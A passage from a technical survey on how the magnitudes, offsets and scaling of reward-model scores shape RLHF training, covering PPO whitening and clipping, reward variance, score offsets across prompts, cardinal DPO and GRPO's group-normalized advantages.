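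The factor of probability also means that an error that would ruin the optimum can have little effect early in training. Suppose a fifth response, E, has a base probability of one in a million and a greatly inflated score of 20, while D scores 3. At β = 1, the optimal policy would give E 99% of the probability, an extreme case of what heavy-tailed reward errors can do. But E's logit initially rises at a rate of about 0.00002. Shang and colleagues prove that over a fixed amount of training, errors on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect, even with exact gradients computed over every response. Real training uses samples, in which E would rarely appear.

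### Value functions, whitening and clipping

PPO estimates advantages with a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. A token's advantage is a weighted sum of the changes in this prediction from that token onward, including the final change from the last prediction to the actual reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes training the value function to minimize squared error, so it learns to approximate the average reward. The average depends on the magnitudes of the rewards, whereas a network that predicted the median would give 1 for the example whether D scored 3, 6 or 16.

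Doubling all rewards also quadruples the value function's squared error. The loss function in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 0.1 times half the mean squared error to the policy's loss. If the policy and the value function share parameters, the units of the reward therefore affect how much training goes into each.

Implementations commonly reduce this dependence by whitening the advantages: subtracting their mean over a batch and dividing by their standard deviation. The textbook's code does this, and so does TRL, a widely used training library. The step is important in TRL's PPO implementation, according to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025). Suppose a batch contains only the example's prompt, with responses in their base-policy proportions. If D scores 6, whitening reduces D's advantage from 4.7 to 2.7 and C's from 0.7 to 0.4. If D scores 3, their advantages stay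 at 2.0 and 1.0. The gap between the two cases therefore narrows for D but widens for C. The cases still differ because whitening removes the common scale of the advantages but keeps their relative sizes.

Even with whitened advantages, the effect of the KL coefficient β depends on the reward scale. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, so whitening divides both by the same number and leaves their balance unchanged. PPO-max, the recipe Zheng and colleagues recommend, first normalizes the rewards using their running mean and standard deviation, then adds the KL penalty. Doubling all scores therefore has no lasting effect on the balance between reward and penalty.

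Huang and colleagues also tried whitening the rewards of individual tokens, which consist of a KL penalty for every token and the reward model's score at the end. Their code divides by the standard deviation but restores the original mean. Whitening made the summaries shorter, possibly because restoring the mean adds the same constant to every token's reward, so the total added depends on the length of the response. A positive affine transformation of token rewards can therefore change even the ranking of whole responses.

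Fixed rewards in the code cause similar problems. Huang and colleagues shifted their reward models' scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and gave any response that didn't finish within the length limit a reward of −1. For one post, their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the supervised model's finished summary −3.4, which is lower than the reward an unfinished response would have received.

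Clipping limits extreme scores. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues normalized rewards and then clipped them at 0.3 standard deviations from the mean. In the example, this gives A, B, C and D rewards of −0.30, −0.17, 0.30 and 0.30 if D scores 6, and −0.30, 0, 0.30 and 0.30 if D scores 3. The error in D's score has almost no effect, but C and D are now tied, so training no longer favors the best response over the second best.

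Tight clipping made training more stable for a while, but divergence from the initial model and other warning signs kept rising. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that the policy would eventually collapse into repetitive patterns that exploit the reward model. Looser clipping led to higher rewards later in training but not necessarily to better responses in human evaluation. Merely dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy kept training stable for long.

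PPO separately limits changes to the policy by clipping. Once training on a batch has moved a token's probability by more than a set limit, typically 20%, in the direction its advantage favors, that token stops contributing to the gradient. This limits the effect of an inflated score within one batch, but the same score can keep moving the policy in later batches.

### Reward variance and learning speed

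The variance of the scores under the current policy limits how fast the average score can rise. For the simple policy with one logit per response, the initial rate of increase is the sum of the squares of the rates in the table above, which is 0.52 with D at 6 and 0.24 with D at 3. This sum cannot exceed the variance because it weights each squared advantage by the square of the response's probability, while the variance weights it by the probability itself.

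Razin and colleagues also show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small, which keeps the initially small gradient from growing quickly. They use this to derive their lower bound on training time, which holds for any language model that generates text token by token with a softmax.

The dependence on variance is partly a matter of units, since multiplying scores by c multiplies their variance by c². The theory removes the freedom to rescale by confining rewards to the range from −1 to 1, but a perfectly accurate reward model can still have a tiny variance. Suppose it gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and gives −1 to a disastrous response that the policy produces once in a million times. The ranking is correct and the scores span the whole range, but their variance is only about 0.0001 because nearly all of that range separates a response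 that almost never occurs from the rest.

Conversely, a policy can improve quickly under a reward model that misranks almost every pair of responses, if the model scores one good response far above all others. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is then at most proportional to the inverse of that response's initial probability. They also prove that, of two reward models, each can be much better than the other for training some initial policies. Both results assume exact gradients and a separate logit for every response, so they show only that these outcomes are possible.

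The experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter model suggest that variance matters in practice too. On the common scale, the five trained reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 under the initial policy, compared with 0.26 for the gold reward and 0.11 for its compressed version. The higher variance explains how training on a flawed reward model could initially raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

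Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward after one epoch, and accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues deliberately made accurate but low in variance, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy also had a clear benefit, since policies trained with more accurate reward models had usually moved less far from the initial policy at a given level of gold reward.

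A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second set of experiments with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every initial policy. Because that model was inaccurate, the gold reward did not rise correspondingly.

If all responses to a prompt receive the same reward, the policy gradient contains no information about which was better. Some training methods now therefore favor prompts whose responses receive different rewards. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and others that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

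Shang and colleagues add that even errors in how a reward ranks responses can help training. They prove that a mediocre response can draw probability away from a better but rarer one and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the mediocre response low, even below worse responses, can prevent the stall. Their proof concerns only the speed of training, for a single prompt and a simplified softmax policy.

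### Ranking accuracy as a predictor of results

If both order and magnitude affect policy-gradient training, a test of ranking accuracy should predict best-of-n results better than PPO results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones.

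In the best-of-n experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open instruction-tuned model, on seven standard tests. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average performance of the responses it chose. A strong correlation is expected because both the benchmark and best-of-n require picking a good response from a fixed set.

The same language model was then trained with PPO, separately for each of 17 reward models. Benchmark scores roughly indicated which reward models would do badly, but those that suited the policy and scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good training results. With these, the policy rose from 54.1 points to close to the 60.3 that a comparable model achieved with direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

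PPO results were much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, or was trained on a different kind of prompt than PPO used. In these cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced little or no improvement. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not eliminate the difference.

This fits Razin and colleagues' result that the best reward model depends on the policy, but it isn't direct evidence that magnitudes are responsible. A mismatched reward model may also rank the policy's own responses less accurately, and Malik and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. They also reported the best checkpoint from runs with various settings, which is a sensible way to find out what a reward model can achieve but can hide differences in learning speed and any decline after that checkpoint.

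Other results suggest caution about benchmark rankings. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse performance after RLHF. Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by weighting each ranking error by how much it should harm policy-gradient training with a particular initial policy. The resulting measures usually predicted performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

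## Score offsets and comparisons across prompts

Comparisons within prompts leave one constant per prompt undetermined. Expected-reward training averages scores over many prompts, and these arbitrary constants don't distort the result on average. However, they can make training noisier, and they change the outcome of several other common uses of scores.

### Where the offset cancels

Add a constant f(x) to every score for prompt x. In the tilted distribution, the weight of each response becomes

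π₀(y | x) exp([r(x, y) + f(x)]/β) = exp(f(x)/β) · π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Adding an offset f(x) to the reward multiplies each response's unnormalized probability and the normalizing sum Z(x) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), so the probabilities stay the same, as *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves. A real language model uses one set of parameters for all prompts and may not reach the ideal distribution for each of them. The offset still doesn't affect which parameters are best, because it only adds the average of f(x) over prompts to the objective, and that average is the same for every policy.

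The offset also cancels in the expected policy gradient. For one prompt, the gradient of the expected score is the sum over responses of r(x, y)∇π(y | x). The offset adds f(x) times the sum of ∇π(y | x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, rewrite the gradient using only score differences:

Σ [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] π(y₂ | x) ∇π(y₁ | x),

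where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Any constant shared by both scores drops out of each pair.

### Noise and the value function

In practice, training estimates this gradient from a few sampled responses, so the choice of baseline affects the estimate. Suppose a batch contains two prompts, each with the four responses A to D and the usual base probabilities. The scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the first prompt and 10, 11, 12 and 13 for the second. If the baseline is each prompt's own average, D's advantage is 2 for both prompts. If the baseline is the overall average of 6, D's advantage is −3 for the first prompt and 7 for the second.

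With the shared baseline, each time the policy answers the first prompt with D, the update makes D less likely. D still gains on average, because the other responses have even lower advantages and pushing them down raises D. But a single sample says much less about the right direction:

| Baseline | Mean update to D's logit | Variance from one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt's own average | 0.20 | 0.29 |
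| Shared average, first prompt | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Shared average, second prompt | 0.20 | 4.14 |

The offsets also raise the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 5.1. Whitening over the batch divides by this standard deviation, which shrinks the useful differences within each prompt about fivefold.

In practice, average scores differ widely between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored a set of human-rated responses with eighteen reward models and AI judges. Differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in these scores, compared with 26% for the human ratings. At those shares, the variance of scores around a common average is roughly two to three times the variance around each prompt's own average.

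PPO's value function can account for the offset, but only after learning it. In the two-prompt example, a value function that predicts 6 for both prompts has a mean squared error of 26, of which 25 comes from the difference in level between the prompts. Wu and colleagues object that learning the offset takes effort even though it carries no information about preferences, and that PPO can produce different policies from two reward models that predict identical preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* also says that such a value function can be hard to train.

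Wu and colleagues instead sample two responses to each prompt and weight the update by the difference in their scores, so they need no value function. Their method achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO. But it also updates whole responses rather than individual tokens, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the offset. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that with more than two responses per prompt, subtracting the group's mean score removes the offset exactly.

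### Where the offset changes the result

The offset cancels only if the scores enter the objective linearly. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any nonlinear transformation is sensitive to the offset. For example, if two responses to one prompt score 0 and 3, the logistic function turns their scores into 0.50 and 0.95. If two responses to another prompt score 10 and 13, it turns their scores into numbers just below 1 that differ by only 0.00004, so training would hardly distinguish the responses. Clipping all scores at 5 would make the second pair equal and leave the first pair unchanged.

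Using a single threshold for all prompts has the same weakness, as does choosing training data from a pool of responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset. For five of six reward models, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half but 46% to 60% of a related dataset. Some of that increase may be due to better responses in the related dataset, but a developer who sees only the scores cannot tell how much.

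Language models can safely be compared by their mean score if they answer the same prompts, because the offsets then add the same amount to each mean. If the prompts differ, a model that gives worse answers can score higher. In the example above, a model that always gives the best answer to the first prompt scores 3, while a model that always gives the worst answer to the second scores 10.

Offsets can also undermine the practice of combining several reward models by taking their minimum. The purpose is caution, since a response should then score well only if every reward model scores it well. Suppose that for each of two prompts, the first reward model scores response Q 3 points above response P, while the second scores Q 1 point below P. The second model's offsets differ between the prompts:

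| Prompt | Response | First reward model | Second reward model | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | Q | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | P | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| 2 | Q | 4 | −10 | −10 |

The minimum is higher for Q on the first prompt and for P on the second, although each reward model predicts the same preferences for both prompts. The minimum effectively uses only the model with the lower offset. If both models gave P a score of 1, the minimum would be higher for P on both prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the minimum and the median "meaningless" when the offsets differ between reward models. The mean avoids this problem because the average of several offsets is just another offset.

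### Reference levels

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the score offset during reward model training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every pair's average score toward zero. This assumes that every pair has the same average quality, which is false when one prompt has two excellent responses and another has two bad ones. The penalty is still adequate for combining reward models trained on the same pairs, because those models only need a common zero point.

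Wang and colleagues instead subtract a reference score from each reward model's scores before transforming and combining them. For harmlessness, the reference is the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness it is a high quantile of the base policy's scores. A response with a centered score of zero is rated as good as the reference, so scores are comparable across prompts only to the extent that the references are. For example, a refusal is a good answer to a request for bomb-making instructions but a poor answer to a request for a recipe, so a score of zero represents a different quality of response on each prompt.

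*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) defines the reward as the predicted probability that a response beats a known good reference answer to the same prompt. This leaves no free offset, but it complicates the value function because the policy is not given the reference. The value function is inconsistent with the policy if it takes the reference as input, and inconsistent with the reward if it doesn't.

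In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to improve PPO by sampling a few reference responses to each prompt from the base policy before training. During training, they subtract the average score of these responses from the score of each new response to that prompt. In an evaluation by GPT-4, with human annotators deciding the unclear cases, their model beat ordinary PPO on 32% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 15%. On helpfulness prompts, wins exceeded losses by 3 percentage points with one reference response per prompt and by 18.5 with five. The larger margin with five would be expected if the benefit came from removing offsets, since a single reference response gives a noisy estimate of a prompt's offset.

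Shen and colleagues also argue that the subtraction penalizes prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In their simplified analysis, rewards are 0 or 1, and the reward model accepts a bad response with probability c₀ and rejects a good one with probability c₁. If a share g of the policy's responses is good, the average raw reward is

c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)g.

Errors therefore shrink the reward for improving g even before the subtraction. The subtraction removes a constant, which changes neither the expected gradient nor the optimum, so its benefit must come from lower variance or from making the value function easier to learn.

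Their full method also rescales the contrastive reward, multiplying it by the running mean of the raw scores divided by the running mean of the contrastive rewards. If these means are 1 and 0.5, the factor is 2. Adding 10 to every raw score raises the factor to 22, which makes the KL penalty eleven times weaker relative to the reward. An offset that the subtraction removes therefore still affects the scale of the reward. The experiments do not separate the effect of rescaling from that of subtraction.

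#### When the offset carries information

Removing the offset does no harm in a policy gradient, but it can when a developer selects data across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled four human-rated responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The selected responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the average score of twelve reference responses lowered the average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models, even though it left every ranking within a prompt unchanged.

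The two largest losses occurred with reward models trained only on comparisons, whose loss function does not constrain the offset. A likely explanation is that one network scores every prompt, so the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones within a prompt also raise the scores of a prompt whose answers are all good. But training does not guarantee this, and on the related dataset 34% to 64% of the variance in scores was between prompts, while the human ratings barely varied between prompts.

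Training on absolute ratings directly constrains the level of each prompt's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with this term selected responses that were 0.12 points better, but it ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3% against 76.1%). This remedy assumes that a rating of 3 means the same thing for every prompt. Better-rated data may not produce a better policy. A preliminary fine-tuning experiment found no difference between data selected with raw scores and data selected with centered scores.

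### Annotating comparisons across prompts

Annotators could also establish the relative levels by comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons mainly because they make labels more accurate. Two responses to the same prompt from the same model are often about equally good, so annotators often pick the wrong one. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues prove that comparisons across prompts are, on average, correct at least as often as comparisons within a prompt, provided that the scores for each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and that accuracy rises with the gap in scores at a diminishing rate.

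In one set of experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons between responses to different prompts chose better responses than models trained on 40,000 comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt comparisons used the two middle-ranked of ten responses, and it mostly disappeared when they used the best and the worst. Randomly chosen pairs differed in quality about as much as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that comparisons across prompts would also improve on the usual practice of pairing responses at random.

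The method assumes that quality has a common scale across prompts and that annotators can apply it. In these experiments, reward models stood in for annotators. They score every prompt–response pair, so any two responses can be compared. People may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law, and some may choose the more important topic instead. The evaluation selected the best response to each prompt, so it shows that rankings within prompts improved, but not whether the learned levels were right.

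### Trading one prompt against another

Even a developer who knew the offsets exactly would not know how much a gain on one prompt is worth against a loss on another. Suppose a change to the policy replaces C with D for one prompt and lowers the score by 2 for a second, equally common prompt. The change is worthwhile if D scores 6, a gain of 4 points, but not if D scores 3, a gain of only 1. Adding a constant to either prompt's scores doesn't affect this calculation, because the constant cancels within each gain or loss. The result depends on the size of the score gaps for one prompt relative to those for the other.

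Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of scores rank all policies identically by mean score only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt.

They then prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their comparison data are identical, so an algorithm must return the same model to both, and one developer gets the wrong model.

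Such conflicts occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem is narrower than the claim that alignment needs cardinal feedback. It treats each label as a fixed fact about which response is better, so it doesn't exclude inferring magnitudes from how often annotators disagree. The paper argues against that inference separately, on the grounds that consistency is a poor measure of importance. The theorem also covers only comparisons within a prompt. Asking which of two whole models someone prefers is an ordinal question too, and the answer directly reveals a trade-off, but judging two general-purpose models properly might take someone weeks. Comparisons between responses to different prompts can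 also help, if a common scale exists. If both responses to one prompt rank between the two responses to a second prompt, the second prompt must have the larger gap.

#### Willingness to pay

The amounts that Whitfill and Slocum's labelers said they would pay are meant to supply the missing scale. Five hired labelers judged responses from public collections of chatbot conversations, and reported that stating an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing a response. In the resulting version of DPO, which can be called cardinal DPO, training minimizes the squared difference between the stated amount and

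β log[π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

where y′ is the better response. This expression is the reward difference that the policy implies under the exponential-tilting solution. Offsets cancel here as well, so the labelers supply only the sizes of the gaps.

The first experiment tested whether these amounts predict people's preferences between models. Labelers saw two models that differed on only three prompts, gave a preference and an amount for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. In 90% of the 401 trials, cardinal DPO favored a model the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the rates were 92% for cardinal DPO and 33% for ordinary DPO.

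This test is the most direct evidence for the method because it measures the trade-off that comparisons leave open. It also shows that counting wins usually gives the same answer. The results call for some caution because the same labelers provided both the amounts and the overall choices, so some may have just added up their amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

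In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the labelers. Cardinal DPO received the exact score differences, while ordinary DPO received only their signs. Cardinal DPO reached an average gold reward about 50% higher than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. This shows how much magnitudes can help when, unlike human answers, they contain no error and use the same units as the test.

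The third experiment trained on the real amounts, with modest results:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since cardinal DPO lost accuracy on matters of style and gained it where labelers would pay more. But both methods were close to chance on the unweighted measure, and the results depended heavily on β. At β = 0.01 cardinal DPO led 65% to 50%, while at β = 0.25 both methods ranked the preferred response higher only 34% of the time.

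#### Is money a common scale?

Treating the amounts as a common scale assumes that five dollars is worth exactly five times as much as one dollar, whoever is paying. The labelers also never paid the amounts they stated, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis from environmental economics in support of using stated amounts. Overstating every amount by the same factor would do no harm, because it wouldn't change any trade-off. However, if labelers overstated amounts more for some kinds of prompts, such as medical ones, the trade-offs between prompts would be distorted.

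Combining amounts from different labelers is harder to justify. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying scores by a constant changes nothing. That is true for one person's scores, but using a different constant for each person assumes that all five labelers care equally strongly about the prompts they saw. No two labelers rated the same training example, so someone who saw mostly trivial prompts would have their amounts inflated relative to someone who saw serious ones. On a small separate set that several labelers did rate, their agreement was only about 67%.

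It is also unclear whose monetary valuations should count. Whitfill and Slocum interpret the target as the developer's preferences, but the amounts come from labelers, who may not value accurate medical advice as highly as a patient would. These objections are good reasons not to treat the amounts as precise measurements, but weaker reasons to do without them, because training on comparisons alone also makes tradeoffs between prompts, at rates nobody chose.

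## Group-normalized advantages in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes both the offset and the scale of each prompt's scores. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO resembles PPO but has no value function. The policy generates a group of G responses to each prompt, commonly 8 or 16, and GRPO computes the baseline from their scores.

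### From scores to advantages

Let r₁ to r_G be the scores of the group, m their mean and s their standard deviation. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s, where s² = [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_G − m)²]/G,

and every token of the response receives this advantage. If all the scores are equal, the formula gives 0/0, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, define as zero.

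Multiplying all of a prompt's scores by a positive number a and adding b leaves the advantages unchanged. The mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s, so the new advantage is (arᵢ + b − am − b)/(a·s) = Aᵢ. The numbers a and b can differ from prompt to prompt, whereas whitening over a batch removes only a scale that all prompts share. Many implementations add a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, so the scale doesn't cancel exactly when a group's scores are nearly equal.

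Other increasing transformations do change the advantages, as shown below for a group with one sample each of A, B, C and D.

| Response | D at 3 | D at 6 | D at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −0.99 | −0.73 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.55 | −0.57 |
| C | +0.45 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| D | +1.34 | +1.65 | +1.72 |

Raising D's score from 3 to 6 lifts the mean from 1.5 to 2.25, which is above C's score of 2. The update then pushes C's probability down instead of up, even though C is still the second-best response, so GRPO with a group of four is a cardinal method.

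D's own advantage hardly grows between a score of 6 and a score of 16 because no advantage can exceed √(G − 1). To see why, let d be the amount by which one score exceeds the mean. The deviations of the other G − 1 scores must then add up to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(G − 1), which happens when those scores are all equal. So

Gs² ≥ d² + d²/(G − 1) = d²G/(G − 1),

which gives d/s ≤ √(G − 1). The limit is 1.73 for a group of 4, 2.65 for 8 and 3.87 for 16.

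An inflated score can still do harm, mostly by weakening the comparison among the other responses. As D's score grows, the advantages of A, B and C all approach −0.58. The gap between C's and A's advantages falls from 1.79 when D scores 3 to 0.31 when D scores 16, so the update then contains little information about which of the two is better.

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for normally distributed scores. An extreme score raises the standard deviation of its own group, so normalization shrinks large deviations more than moderate ones. They call the resulting advantage estimate biased. They also warn that advantages grow without bound when a group's scores are nearly equal, but the limit of √(G − 1) rules that out.

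When scores are nearly equal, trivial differences produce full-sized advantages. Scores of 2.000, 2.001, 2.002 and 2.006 give the same advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 6. If the differences are only noise in the reward model, the policy trains on that noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of the normalized gradient estimate. For a given amount of noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. However, shrinking all of a prompt's score gaps by the same factor has no effect on GRPO, whereas it slows ordinary policy gradients.

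### Groups of two and large groups

With two responses, the mean lies halfway between the scores. Each score is half the gap away from it, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. The advantages are therefore +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one, as Vojnovic and Yun point out. Only the sign of the score difference matters, so GRPO with groups of two is an ordinal method. (Advantages computed from ranks have this property at every group size.)

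A response's average advantage is then the probability that it beats another response from the policy minus the probability that it loses. In very large groups, the sample mean and standard deviation approach the policy's own, and the average advantage becomes the response's score minus the expected score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For the base policy in the example, the average advantages are:

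| Response | Groups of two | Large groups, D at 6 | Large groups, D at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| B | +0.10 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| C | +0.60 | +0.40 | +1.00 |
| D | +0.90 | +2.71 | +2.00 |

The first column is the same for any score of D above 2. The large-group columns depend on D's score and match the advantages PPO gets by whitening a batch of responses to this one prompt.

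Magnitudes start to matter with groups of three, because rescaling and adding a constant can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order, but generally can't do this for three. The effect of normalization doesn't always change steadily with group size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied rewards that include a bonus for diverse answers and found that dividing by the standard deviation shifted the policy's long-run answer shares by up to 0.19, a shift that rose and fell as groups grew.

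#### Near ties

Because normalization removes the scale of the rewards, GRPO can turn a tiny difference in score into near certainty. Vojnovic and Yun derive where training settles for a prompt with only two possible answers, ignoring PPO-style clipping. Whatever the size of the score gap, the higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β with groups of two, and at least 1/(1 + β²) with very large groups.

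Suppose β = 0.04, reported as a default setting in TRL, and the better of two answers has a base probability of 10% and a reward 0.01 points higher than the other's. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators would prefer the better answer 50.2% of the time. Its probability would rise to 12.5% under the KL-regularized objective, but under GRPO it would rise to 96.4% with groups of two and 99.9% with very large groups.

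GRPO's usual penalty differs from the one in the KL-regularized objective. Vojnovic and Yun show that, near the point where training settles, its gradient is that of the divergence of the base policy from the optimized policy, rather than the reverse. This difference doesn't explain the near certainty, because with the KL-regularized objective's penalty and groups of two, GRPO would still multiply the better answer's odds by exp(1/β), or about 72 billion.

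In large groups, dividing the reward by the group's standard deviation s is equivalent to multiplying β by s. Rescaling the reward model's scores therefore doesn't change the effect of a given β, unlike in the KL-regularized objective. But the equivalent coefficient for the unnormalized reward, βs, varies between prompts and during training. As the policy concentrates on one response, s falls and the penalty weakens relative to the reward.

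### Right-or-wrong rewards

Much of the research on GRPO concerns mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. With only two possible rewards, every strictly increasing transformation is also a positive affine one. For example, changing the rewards to −5 and 20 is the same as multiplying them by 25 and subtracting 5. Within a prompt, using the rewards' magnitudes is therefore equivalent to using only their order. This still leaves open how much weight each prompt should get.

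If k of the G responses are correct, the standard deviation is s = √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the GRPO update for the prompt equals

s × (average gradient of the correct responses − average gradient of the incorrect ones),

where each gradient is that of the response's log-probability. Subtracting the mean without dividing by s gives the same expression with s² in place of s. In a group of eight, a prompt with one correct response then has a multiplier 44% as large as a prompt with four. Dividing by s raises that to 66%. Normalization thus increases the relative weight of very hard prompts, and also of very easy ones, since s is the same for one correct response as for seven.

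Groups with only correct or only incorrect responses produce no update either way. If each response is correct with probability p, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Bay and Yearick calculate that it would happen in 44% of groups of eight in Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates.

### Objectives for the success probability

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several common algorithms maximize the average, over prompts, of an increasing function h(p) of the success probability p. Each algorithm corresponds to a different h.

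By definition, p is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses y. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the gradient of p is the expected value of R∇log π(y | x), where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. This is the ordinary policy gradient, so plain policy gradient training maximizes p itself.

Rejection sampling here trains on the correct responses and discards the rest. The average of ∇log π over the correct responses is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. If the developer draws a fixed number M of responses and skips the prompt when none is correct, the objective is only approximately log p. Its derivative with respect to p is [1 − (1 − p)ᴹ]/p, which is close to 1/p unless p is small compared with 1/M.

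For GRPO with large groups, subtracting the mean doesn't change the expected gradient, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The expected update is therefore

∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

Dividing by the variance instead would give the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. The derivative of each function is the weight the algorithm gives to a small increase in p:

| Method | Objective | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
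|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Division by variance | log-odds | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |

All of these functions rank the possible success rates on one prompt identically, but they weigh trade-offs between prompts differently. Suppose a developer can raise one prompt's success rate from 1% to 5% or another's from 50% to 60%. The average of p favors the second improvement, while the averages of log p and arcsin √p favor the first. How much the size of a difference matters is therefore now a question about the success rates of prompts rather than the scores of responses.

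Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any h to p itself. With one prompt, the same policies maximize every increasing function of p. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible model maximizes all of these objectives by always answering correctly. They compare choosing h to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better loss depends on the task. They acknowledge that h may affect the course of training. If a model cannot solve every prompt, or if training stops before it can, the choice of h can also affect which prompts it solves.

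GRPO emphasizes hard prompts less than the table suggests when groups are small. At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct response. Bay and Yearick calculate that the expected GRPO update is then 54% of its large-group value, and that a group of 69 would be needed to reach 95% of that value. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO still improved the hardest prompts, where mean subtraction alone stalled.

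### Leaving out the standard deviation

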